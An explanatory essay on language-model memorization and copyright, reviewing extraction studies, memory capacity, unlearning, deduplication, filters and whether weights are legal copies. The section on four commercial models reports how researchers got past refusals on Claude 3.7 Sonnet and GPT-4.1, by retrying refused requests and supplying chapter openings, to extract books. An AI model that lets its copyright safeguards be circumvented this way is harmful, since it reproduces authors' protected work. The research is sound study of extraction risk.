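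The 19.4% can't be taken as the method's false-positive rate, though, because all three models had probably seen the novel in training, so some of their matches may be memorized text. The control versions of Gemini and DeepSeek produced unbroken matches of 64 and 90 words, which are much too long to be accidents. As Cooper noted, the experiment varied how the team altered the models, not whether the models had seen the book. Neither side can therefore use it to separate memory from chance.

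#### Fragments, cost and the market

Liu's team also argued that the outputs "could well substitute for the source works", and asked why anyone would comply with a paywall if a prompt could produce the text. Their evidence for this is much weaker than their evidence of memorization. To read a novel this way, a reader would have to pick the matching fragments out of thousands of outputs and put them in order. She would need a copy of the novel to identify the genuine fragments, and even before that to make the summaries. By Judge Leval's reasoning about scattered snippets in *Google Books*, a high coverage score is weak evidence of substitution unless the text is continuous.

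The researchers also did not report what the experiments cost. Cooper estimated that the team generated more than 24,000 books' worth of text, and that the GPT-4o part alone cost about $11,500 at discounted prices. That is about $140 for each book, far more than the price of a paperback.

The cost is a good answer to the claim about whole books but a weaker one for single passages, because at the same prices a 500-word output costs about a cent. If that output contains 400 consecutive words of an essay, the essayist can fairly complain, and neither the coverage score nor the total bill is relevant to her complaint. She would need to show how often an ordinary request produces the passage, which the experiments did not measure.

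## How much copyrighted text has been recovered from language models

Researchers have recovered almost the whole text of a few famous books from language models, but almost nothing of most other books they have tested. Both findings come from the same studies, and sometimes from the same model, so authors and developers can each cite results that support their position.

### Extraction research before 2025

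Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published the original study of extracting training text from large language models in 2021. Later work by overlapping groups established the standard 50-token test and found that larger models reproduce more of their training text and that longer prompts bring out more of it. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, although the usual test had failed because of ChatGPT's safeguards and its training as a chatbot.

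*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr. Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service, and the fine-tuned model reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles. Liu and colleagues later applied the same approach to whole books, but Cooper disputes the measure they used.

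This early work reported low average rates. For Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, the average was about 0.6% of passages from one large collection of books, yet the model had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Defendants in copyright suits have often relied on low averages like this to call memorization a rare bug.

### Two hundred books and fourteen models

For a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues took 200 books from Books3, an unauthorized collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated online and that Meta used to train its Llama models. They drew 100 titles at random and chose the other 100 to include popular books, obscure books and books by authors suing Meta. They ran their sliding-window test on 14 open-weight models in more than 3,000 experiments.

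The models fell into three groups:

- Several generations of Llama, along with the Pythia models, whose developers trained them on Books3.
- DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, whose developers had not said whether they used Books3. The results suggest that these models had seen at least parts of some of the books.
- Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. It served mainly as a control.

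The main measure was extraction coverage, the share of a book's characters in passages above the threshold of one exact copy in 1,000 attempts.

For most of the 200 books, most models produced little or nothing beyond the copyright notice. Examples include David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly* and Graham Greene's *The Third Man*. Llama 3.1 70B had higher coverage on more books than any other model in the study, but even its coverage was below 2% for most books.

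At the other extreme, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96.3%. It had also memorized all or nearly all of a few other books, including *The Great Gatsby* and *Ulysses*. Its coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49.1%, compared with about 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and about 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, two models of similar size.

The table below compares the Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the authors' suit against Meta. The table's thresholds are stricter than one exact copy in 1,000 attempts. At the one-in-two threshold, a user who entered 50 tokens from the book would get the next 50 about half the time.

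| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1 in 100 | *Harry Potter*, at least 1 in 2 | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1 in 100 | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models were trained on both books. For *Sandman Slim*, the premise that models do not retain the text looks close to true in every model the researchers tested, at least for exact wording. For the Harry Potter novel, it is plainly false of Llama 3.1 70B and almost true of Pythia 12B. The researchers also found that memorization differed between books by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff.

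Some low scores depended on the length of the prompts. Llama 3.1 70B had about 12.5% coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts, which are about 600 words long. Parts of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* were not recovered at any prompt length. Neither was *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after Meta had trained the model, apart from its copyright notice and some well-known quotations. The longer prompts were therefore recovering memorized text, and a low score with short prompts doesn't show that a book is absent from the weights.

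Requiring an exact match also misses some memorization. In one example, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of continuing a passage of *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but about a 35.8% chance of producing either the exact text or one of two slightly different versions. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to count such near-copies with less computation. Instead of sampling a model's output as many as 100,000 times, the method tracks the 20 or so most probable continuations as it moves through the passage. On Wikipedia text, it raised the share of passages that could be extracted from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%.

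### One novel from six tokens

High coverage does not mean that a whole book can be extracted in one piece, because the sliding-window test prompts the model with a new piece of the real book for every passage. A reader would need about half the book to recover the other half. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to make Llama 3.1 70B write out *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with almost no help.

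The researchers gave the model a marker for the start of a text, followed by the novel's first six tokens, "Mr. and Mrs. D". Their program looked for the most probable continuation and added it to the prompt 50 tokens at a time. Once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, the program dropped the oldest ones, so the prompt soon contained only text the model had generated. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the researchers inserted the next chapter heading when it did. They supplied nothing else from the book.

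The output was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page novel, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 means identical. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitalization and the marking of italics, though the model sometimes skipped a one-line paragraph. The method involves no random choices, so repeating it with the same settings should produce the same text.

The researchers call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the other books they tested. But it refutes the general claim that weights hold only statistical patterns and no particular work, because those patterns can be specific enough to reproduce an entire novel.

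### Four commercial models

Llama 3.1 70B is an open-weight model, and the version in these tests continues whatever text it receives. Companies train their chatbots to refuse some requests, and many also filter what the chatbots write. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those safeguards prevent the recovery of books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. The tests ran between mid-August and mid-September 2025.

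The researchers gave each model a short piece of a book's opening, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request, but the researchers had to bypass safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. They also adjusted the settings for all four models to get more text.

The researchers counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book, a much stricter test than the 50-token standard. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The table shows the longest single passage and the cost of the continuation requests for four of the books.

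| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 6,658 words, $119.97 | 821 words, $1.37 | 9,070 words, $2.44 | 6,337 words, $8.16 |
| *The Hobbit* | 8,835 words, $134.87 | 205 words, $0.16 | 571 words, $0.52 | 1,816 words, $23.40 |
| *Frankenstein* | 8,732 words, $55.41 | 474 words, $0.19 | 448 words, $0.38 | 275 words, $77.12 |
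| *A Game of Thrones* | 1,091 words, $124.49 | none, $0.16 | 138 words, $0.36 | 836 words, $42.36 |

By comparison, the longest exact string that Nasr's team had extracted from ChatGPT in 2023 was slightly over 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 words.

The researchers tried 13 books that the models had probably seen in training, 11 of them still under American copyright. They recovered at least 94% of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet: the Harry Potter novel, *1984*, and two whose copyrights have expired, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. They also recovered at least 32% of three more books from that model. But most runs across the four models recovered 10% of the book or less. Extraction failed at the first step on every model for Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War* and for the control, a novel from July 2025 that none of the models could have seen in training.

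The researchers recovered only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* from Grok 3, but the book is so long that this was about 3,700 words. The version of *The Great Gatsby* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 97.5%, yet it read poorly because it repeated long passages of its own text.

GPT-4.1 refused to continue the Harry Potter novel after the first chapter. The researchers then tried the books again one chapter at a time, supplying each chapter's first sentence and repeating requests that the model had refused, and recovered more text. GPT-4.1 had memorized passages that did not appear in the first test because it refused to continue. For the developers' argument, this is evidence that the text is in the model and partial evidence that it stays there, since a persistent tester got past the refusals but had to supply more of the book to do it.

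Gemini 2.5 Pro was much worse than Google's book search at keeping copyrighted text from users. The passages recovered from the model, in order, made up more than three-quarters of the Harry Potter novel, and the longest was about 11% of the book. Recovering them cost less than a paperback. Researchers for the authors who sued Google pieced together scattered fragments from its search snippets, but these never reached 16% of a book.

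The researchers used different settings for each of the four products, chose the settings that produced the most text, and generally reported the best single run, so the study doesn't rank the products. When they changed two of Gemini 2.5 Pro's settings, the amount they recovered varied widely. They also picked mainly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, so the high scores come from books that were likely to be recoverable.

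The zero for GPT-4.1 on *A Game of Thrones* leaves out another kind of copying. The model wrote its own version of the opening scene, in which a young knight, Ser Waymar, fights pale figures that come out of a forest. The researchers searched the novel for phrases from samples of this text and found no extraction. But the characters and events are George R. R. Martin's, and a detailed retelling can infringe copyright even if it repeats none of the original sentences. All four models often produced such text, but the researchers did not measure how much.

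### Why models memorize some works and not others

According to Cooper and colleagues, nobody fully understands why a model memorizes one text and not another. Repetition is one of the better-supported explanations. A passage that occurs in hundreds of places in the training data pushes the weights towards the same wording hundreds of times. The seven largest models in the 2025 study all memorized the same two passages of *Beloved*, both of which contain famous lines that many websites quote.

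Phi 4 is a cleaner example, because its developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. The researchers could extract text from only four small areas of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and that text consisted of widely repeated quotations, including some from the King James Bible and one from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. A model can therefore reproduce part of a book without having been trained on the book.

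Popularity probably increases memorization largely because people quote and copy popular books more often, which repeats their text in the training data. The researchers suspected this when they chose their sample, and the most heavily memorized books were often famous ones. But they did not count how often each book's text appeared there, so the link remains an inference. The low scores for *The Alchemist* in the DeepSeek and Qwen models also suggest that popularity alone does not guarantee heavy memorization.

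Larger models generally memorize more. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reproduced only portions of it. Some books are exceptions. At the strictest threshold in the table above, Pythia 12B had memorized more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B had, although both shares were tiny.

The developer's choices also affect how much a model memorizes. Meta trained every generation of Llama on Books3, yet newer models typically memorized more of particular books than older ones of similar size. The study did not isolate which of Meta's changes caused this. Models of similar size from different companies also memorized different amounts, even of books that all the companies had very probably used, such as the Harry Potter novel. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that the amount a model memorizes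 results from choices made in training, such as whether to remove duplicates from the training data. Earlier research had found that removing them reduces memorization.

This weakens any suggestion that developers who train on books must accept however much their models memorize. Developers could reply that the training choices that increase memorization also make models more capable, but these studies did not test that.

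### Regurgitation in ordinary use

In all of these experiments, researchers were trying to extract particular texts. Few customers do that, and developers respond to such evidence by saying that deliberate extraction breaks their terms of use and that regurgitation is otherwise rare. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models also reproduce training text when given ordinary writing tasks.

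The researchers used 3,696 prompts, such as requests for a travel post about Rwanda or an explanation of an everyday question. They tested models including versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5. Because they did not know what data the companies had trained on, they compared the answers with ten terabytes of web text from before March 2022. They measured the share of each answer made up of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared in that web text, and did not count anything the model could have copied from the prompt.

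On average, the share of a model's output that overlapped with the web in this way ranged from 7% for Gemini to 15% for Claude 3 Opus. The researchers found similar rates in more than 70,000 real conversations from two public collections, although those conversations involved older models.

Fifty characters is only about nine words, well short of the 50 tokens that researchers require as evidence of memorization. The study's researchers acknowledge that matches this short include common phrases as well as rare passages that a model has memorized, and they ran two comparisons to see how much of the overlap was more than coincidence. When they asked the models for news articles about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events from before the end of a model's training as for later ones. They also measured human writing on the same kinds of task, and the overlap was zero for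 at least half of the texts of each kind.

People also produced some of the longest copies. Most human-written film reviews had no overlap, but the average was above 7% because some reviewers had plagiarized extensively.

Long copies were rare. About 2.5% of the models' answers contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000 characters, or roughly 180 words. Factual writing had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing, and answers to requests for encyclopedia entries averaged over 27% overlap. The longest copy in the study came from a request for a tutorial on setting up a web server. Prompts that encouraged originality lowered the average overlap but did not prevent occasional very long copies.

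These findings are of little help to novelists, since half of the models' short stories on one set of prompts had no overlap, but they matter more to people who write manuals and reference articles. The study did not establish who owned the matching text or whether copyright protected it, and some of it may have been standard instructions or text that anyone can reuse. Its figures are also a lower bound, because the companies may have trained on newer or private material that the web collection lacked.

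In September 2026, *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) reported a court dispute over a regurgitation rate of 0.00012%, or about one in 830,000. That is far below the 0.01% in the experiment, but the two rates are comparable only if they use the same minimum length and the same denominator. A rate per conversation, for instance, will be much smaller if most of the conversations have nothing to do with the works in question. A publisher would want to know how often the model copies when someone asks about a subject the publisher has covered.

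### Typical books, newer models and lost sales

The extraction studies are a poor guide to the typical book. The 200 titles in the 2025 study are about 0.1% of Books3, and the researchers picked half of them deliberately, partly for their popularity, so the sample probably overrepresents heavily memorized books. The 0.6% average for Llama 3.1 70B describes typical text better because it comes from randomly chosen passages.

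Later work with a different threshold shows a similar spread. In July 2026, Cooper and colleagues compared three books other than *The Da Vinci Code* with their controls. They found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* but only 31.3% of Coates's book. For *Killer Instinct*, only one 50-token window scored higher than the control. These percentages include passages that no user could realistically extract.

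None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. The newest measurements used Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, and the commercial models in the January study date from 2025 or earlier. Based on size alone, newer and larger models should memorize more, but developers may also have removed more duplicates or improved their filters. When Ahmed's team checked again in December 2025, three months after warning the companies, its method still worked on some of the four systems.

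None of the studies measured sales either. The six-token method needs a computer that can run a 70-billion-weight model, and recovering the Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $120. Cooper and colleagues think people are unlikely to use models this way because there are easier ways to pirate a book. The $2.44 run on Gemini 2.5 Pro makes cost less of an obstacle, but a reader would still have had to write a program and accept a novel with nearly a quarter of its text missing or altered. If repetition is a main cause of memorization, the books easiest to recover from a model will also often be the easiest to find elsewhere.

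## Whether memorized text can be removed or blocked

Accolade could have destroyed its printouts of Sega's code and kept making games from the manual it had written. A developer whose model can reproduce a novel has no separate record of what the model learned, so it has to remove the novel from the weights or block users from getting it. Whether the novel can be removed without damaging the rest of the model depends on how much the model stores and where.

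### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025, *How much do language models memorize?*) measured how much small models can store by training them on random sequences of tokens. Random text has no grammar and no facts, so a model can predict it only by storing it. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so specifying one takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and specifying a sequence of 64 takes 704 bits. To find how much a model had stored, the researchers added up the bits in the whole dataset and subtracted the bits someone would still need to write it down with the trained model's help. As they enlarged the dataset, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

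Other researchers have repeated the test with mixed results. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 3.95 bits per weight for a model with 2.2 million weights, close to the original figure. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight for a different family of very small models. Applying the original figure to a 70-billion-weight model also requires a long extrapolation, because such a model is 3,500 times as big as the largest one in Morris's capacity test, which had about 20 million weights.

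Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, think that earlier estimates are too low because researchers stopped training too soon. They trained small models on made-up facts for up to 40,000 rounds and found that capacity grew exponentially with the model's width. But they didn't count the weights in the table of token vectors, which grew with the number of facts, so the result doesn't show that a model with a fixed vocabulary could store exponentially more text. No training method can make a weight saved in 16 bits, a common format, hold more than 16 bits.

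To convert bits into books, we need to know how many bits it takes to store a novel. A model already trained on English has to store only what it could not have predicted, and a token to which it gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. On a general collection of text, the average uncertainty of the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 is equivalent to a choice among 19 equally likely tokens, or about 4.25 bits per token. A novel of 100,000 words has about 135,000 tokens, so it takes about 574,000 bits, or 72 kilobytes. The table applies this figure to a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, as in the Swiss model Apertus 70B.

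| Bits per weight | Total capacity | Novels it could hold | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (lowest estimate) | 7 GB | about 98,000 | 0.09% |
| 3.6 (Morris and colleagues) | 31.5 GB | about 440,000 | 0.4% |
| 16 (physical ceiling) | 140 GB | about 1.95 million | 1.8% |

Even on the highest estimate of its capacity, the model could hold less than a fiftieth of its training set. On the middle estimate, a single novel would take up only about one part in 440,000 of its capacity, and all of Books3 would take up a little under half. These estimates alone cannot rule out that Llama 3.1 70B stored all of Books3, but the extraction studies show that it did not.

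Real models also need capacity for grammar, facts and skills. When Morris's team switched from random tokens to real text, the models stored details of individual passages until they were full. After that, adding data meant the models had to store information that applied to several passages, and they began to predict new text better while retaining less about any particular passage. A large and varied training set therefore leads a model, on average, to store less wording and more general patterns, but the model can still memorize a passage that is repeated many times.

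### Where memorized text sits

If a model kept memorized wording in one place, a developer could cut it out. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire (2025) came close to this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They split some of OLMo 2's weights into components and estimated how much changing each one would affect the model's average loss over many texts. Changing a component that encodes a general skill has a large effect because many texts rely on it, whereas changing one that helps to recite a single passage has little effect on the average.

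The team then deleted the components with the weakest effect from three of the model's layers, the successive stages through which it processes text. Before the edit, the 7-billion-weight model recited 99.9% of a set of memorized passages exactly. Afterwards it recited 3.4%. On a second set, of historical quotations, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also damaged some abilities much more than others:

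| Task | Share of the original score that the edited model kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

In one example, the model had to add up the sheep in three cities. It wrote out the same steps as before the edit and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. On factual questions, accuracy fell most for rare facts. It fell by 78% on questions about who runs a given company but barely changed on questions about countries' largest cities.

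These losses matter for the legal argument because facts and arithmetic are the unprotected material that developers say they want. The edit removed most of the recitation but also up to a quarter of the factual recall, whereas Accolade's engineers left Sega's creative code out of their manual without losing anything they needed.

Other work finds memorized text in other parts of the model. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) switched off attention heads, the units that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one. They chose heads that the model could lose without doing worse on a standard benchmark. In GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion weights, switching off 729 of 1,200 heads cut the number of sequences the model could recite from 5,540 to 473, and its benchmark score improved slightly. When they used a different benchmark to choose heads,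 they got a different set, and switching those off also reduced recitation. Across three models, recitation fell by 44% to 94%. They concluded that no small group of heads holds the memorized text.

The good benchmark scores are weak evidence of how well other abilities survived, because the researchers used the same benchmark to choose the heads. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) reviews earlier attempts and reports that neurons involved in one memorized sequence also help with other sequences and with ordinary language. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes a memorized paragraph as spread over many triggers in the prompt, with the model's general knowledge of language filling the gaps between them. On that account, a model recites a novel partly through its general knowledge of English, which developers would want to keep.

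### Removing duplicates

Preventing a model from memorizing a text is easier than removing the text later. The most common preventive method is deduplication, in which the developer searches the training data for identical or nearly identical passages and keeps one of each, so that repetition no longer reinforces the wording.

The most favorable result for deduplication comes from Morris and colleagues, who removed every duplicate from a collection of web text cut into 64-token sequences and trained models on increasing amounts of it. With enough data, the models could complete training passages word for word no more often than passages they had never seen. Their remaining correct completions could have come from predicting English well.

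Deduplicating a full-size training set does not prevent all memorization. Two of the models that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro tested were trained on a deduplicated collection, and the researchers still had at least 20,000 memorized sequences to study from each. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) examined models from the same family and includes a category of memorized sequences that occur five times or fewer in the training data, so a model can store a passage that is rarely repeated. Many of the memorized examples were boilerplate computer code, which matters less to copyright owners.

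Famous books are harder to remove from training data because many other documents quote them. A developer who deletes 99 of 100 copies of *The Great Gatsby* can still have its best-known paragraphs in thousands of different essays, reviews and study guides. Deleting all of those would remove much of what people have written about the book.

### Training that skips tokens

A newer measure changes the training itself, which ordinarily calculates the loss on every token. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) proposed leaving some tokens out of the calculation. The model still reads a skipped token as context for the words after it but is never trained to predict it. When the model later starts to recite the passage, it has to guess the skipped token from general knowledge of English and may depart from the original text.

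The software chooses which tokens to skip with a calculation on the tokens just before each position, so it skips the same tokens every time a passage occurs. Skipping tokens at random would not work, because a token skipped on one occasion would be exposed on the next.

Suppose the software skips one token in 50, and the model guesses a skipped token correctly half the time and always gets the rest right. The chance of an exact copy is then about one in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰) for a 500-token passage, which has about ten skipped tokens, and about one half for a 50-token passage, which has about one. The method should therefore protect a page much better than a sentence or two.

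*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports experiments on long passages, with copying measured by a score called Rouge-L. The score is roughly the share of the original's tokens that appear in the output in the right order, so it also catches copies with a few words changed. An ordinary model with 8 billion weights scored above 0.95 on most test passages after seeing them 128 times. Models trained with 2% of tokens skipped stayed below 0.4 and did about as well as ordinary models on tests of general ability.

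The Apertus developers used the method at full scale. According to *Apertus* (2025), they planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data between one and 128 times. They then prompted the finished models with up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens of output with the original. The model with 70 billion weights scored about 0.18 on passages it had never seen and 0.19 on those it had seen 128 times. For the planted passages, the retention premise looks true.

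The method failed for 22 of the 10,672 passages, on which the models scored 0.7 or more. All 22 came from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution, which appear across the web in slightly different forms. An extra line break can change the calculation that places the gaps, so a model can learn a token from one version that was skipped in another. The failure rate was only 0.2%, but a best-selling novel that people widely copy and quote would probably be among the failures. A developer also has to use the method from the start of training, because it does not remove a book that a model has already memorized.

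### Unlearning after training

Unlearning refers to methods that try to make a trained model forget. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) object that the word is used for both removal, which takes the influence of particular training data out of the weights, and suppression, which keeps particular content out of the output. In their view, nobody can find and delete a single work in a model's weights like a row in a database. The dependable way to remove a work is to train a new model without it, which is usually too expensive for a large model. Even then, the new model may produce something close to the removed work. For example, a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still draw him.

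Methods that need less computation adjust the existing weights. A common one trains the model to raise its loss on the text to be forgotten, while training it normally on other text to try to preserve its abilities. Researchers usually consider this successful if the model no longer reproduces the text and still does well on other tasks.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested whether unlearning methods remove text from a model. In one experiment, they applied six methods to a 6-billion-weight model. One method reduced its accuracy on the text to be forgotten from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. Brief retraining on that text raised accuracy to about 77%. This is a harsh test, since any model would learn something from the text. Retraining on unrelated text also restored what the models had lost, but more slowly.

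Recovery after retraining on unrelated text is the more damaging result for unlearning, because a model that has never seen a novel can't learn its wording from unrelated text. *BLUR* (2025) reports that retraining brought back some forgotten content for every method and dataset it tested, even when the retraining text had little to do with the subject. Retraining on nonsense Latin filler slightly increased recovery in some cases. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes that harmless retraining should not bring the text back in a model trained without it, but that unlearned models tend to recover it.

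Rounding a model's weights can undo unlearning. People often store weights in fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) explains that unlearning may change the weights so little that rounding erases the change. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls this one of the easiest attacks because it needs no special prompts or further training.

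Newer methods hold up better after rounding. Two of them, including the one in *Fast Unlearning at Scale*, are reported to do well on a test built around the Harry Potter novels. To pass, a model must stop reproducing the novels but still answer questions about a fan wiki, which is close to the line copyright draws between wording and facts. *GROM* (2026) reports that, after rounding, its edited model still showed as little memory of the novels as a model trained without them, and infers that the edit removed the text instead of hiding it. The result doesn't establish this, because rounding reveals text hidden behind very small changes to the weights, but text hidden in some other way could go undetected and come back with retraining.

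Authors would also request removal one after another. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports making Llama 2 forget several Harry Potter books in turn. The damage to the model accumulated, partly because the books have so much in common, and older methods greatly reduced its general performance. The paper's method limited the decline. Xu's team found it exceptionally hard to make a model forget something permanently without harming the rest of the model, and reported one case that seemed to succeed. A developer facing claims over millions of works would need to do this routinely.

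### Refusals and output filters

The remaining measures leave the memorized text in the model. Training a chatbot to refuse some requests can hide much of it. In experiments by Liu's team, as Cooper recounts them, the longest passage copied from a book was 26 words for the unaltered baseline and more than 460 words after fine-tuning. Cooper considers it well established that further training can make memorized text reappear in a model's output.

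A filter works outside the model. It compares the output with a collection of protected text and stops anything that matches too closely. Because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves, retraining the model can't weaken it as long as the developer keeps running it. But the developer has to keep the protected works, or at least fingerprints of them, for the comparison. This gives the developer a reason to store a library much like Google's.

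A filter set to stop only exact matches will let a passage through if a few words are changed, while one set to stop loose matches will also block a critic who is quoting lawfully. Bogen and colleagues consider filters necessarily imperfect for a similar reason, because whether an output infringes can depend on what someone does with it afterwards. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro warn that a model that no longer reproduces text word for word may still output it in response to longer prompts or a more determined attacker.

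Some methods presented as unlearning belong here too. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning* describes one that leaves the weights unchanged and redirects the model's internal signals as it runs, steering it away from the material it is meant to forget. The method does resist rounding, but the weights still contain everything they did before.

### What each measure lets a developer claim

Some of these measures support a claim that a book is absent from the weights. Others support only a claim that the developer limits how much of the book users can see, as Google did with its scans. Lee reads the technology cases as favouring defendants who installed such limits. Neither claim settles whether the copies made for training were lawful.

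| Measure | Effect on the wording in the weights | Best available claim | If the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the work out of training | It never enters, except through quotations elsewhere | Absence, and no training copy to defend | The claim stands |
| Removing duplicates | The model is less likely to store it | Absence, if tests on that book support it | The claim stands |
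| Skipping tokens | The model is much less likely to store long passages | Absence, with doubts about widely copied works | The claim stands |
| Unlearning | Uncertain, since retraining often brings it back | Confinement, unless retraining tests show that it has gone | Anyone can try to restore the text |
| Refusals | Little or none | Confinement | Anyone can train them away |
| Output filters | None | Confinement | Users simply run the model without the filter |

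The Apertus developers write that further training can reverse any safeguard built into an open-weight model. They accepted that they could not confine memorized text in a model whose weights they published, so they focused mainly on the training data. They removed text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including copies that crawlers had collected years earlier, which came to about 8% of their English data. Further training on other text cannot restore what they removed, though articles from a newspaper that opted out may still be in the data if another site reposted them.

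Cooper and colleagues have suggested that publishing a model like Llama 3.1 could count as distributing copies of the books it memorized. Lee replies that people who download the weights to build on them may have strong fair use defences of their own. Those defences would protect the downloaders, but they wouldn't restore the limits a company gives up by publishing the model. Even if Meta released a version of Llama 3.1 70B with *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* fully removed, the copies people have already downloaded could still reproduce the book.

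## Whether a model's weights are a copy of the works it memorized

A computer can generate nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the weights of Llama 3.1 70B. If those weights are legally a copy of the novel, Meta made a copy by training the model and distributed copies by publishing them, and it needs a defence for both. If they are not, the novelist can complain only about the copies Meta used for training and the text the model produces for users.

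### The definition of a copy

Section 101 of the Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed". People must also be able to perceive, reproduce or otherwise communicate the work from the object, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device".

U.S. copyright law defines copies as material objects, so any copy is strictly the drive that stores a model's weights, not the weights themselves. Likewise, the copy of an e-book is strictly the reader's phone or the bookshop's server. People who call a model a copy mean the hardware that stores it.

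A work is fixed when it is stable enough for people to perceive it for more than a transitory period. Weights easily meet this requirement. Training changes them, but answering a prompt does not, and a developer may use the same file for years.

In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that perforated player-piano rolls were not infringing copies of the music, because they were parts of a machine and nobody read them by eye. Congress brought the rolls under copyright a year later, and the words "any method" in the present definition of a copy continue that policy. OpenAI's statement to the Copyright Office that weights are "large strings of numbers" therefore does not help it much, because a PDF is also a large string of numbers.

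The dispute is whether people can get the work out with the aid of a machine. A computer running the model is a machine, but it also needs a prompt, which may contain part of the work, and it may produce the memorized passage only occasionally. The output must also include enough of the work to matter legally, and courts have no fixed length for this. In 1982 a Texas court held that the words "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug were enough to infringe the copyright in the film. Ten years earlier, an appeals court had refused protection to the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant".

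### Why the output reveals an earlier copy

Cooper and Grimmelmann read the definition as functional: an object is a copy of a work if someone can reconstruct enough of the work from it. In their example, the owner of a Blu-ray disc of the film *Barbie* saves the film to a drive at a lower resolution and in a different format. The drive is then a copy of *Barbie*, and may also be a copy of *Oppenheimer* and of a video-editing program if it stores those too. On this reading, a model that has memorized a novel is a copy of that novel, however the weights encode it and whatever else they hold.

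The copy in the weights is therefore made during training. When a chatbot later prints the passage, it makes another copy, which is evidence of the one already in the weights.

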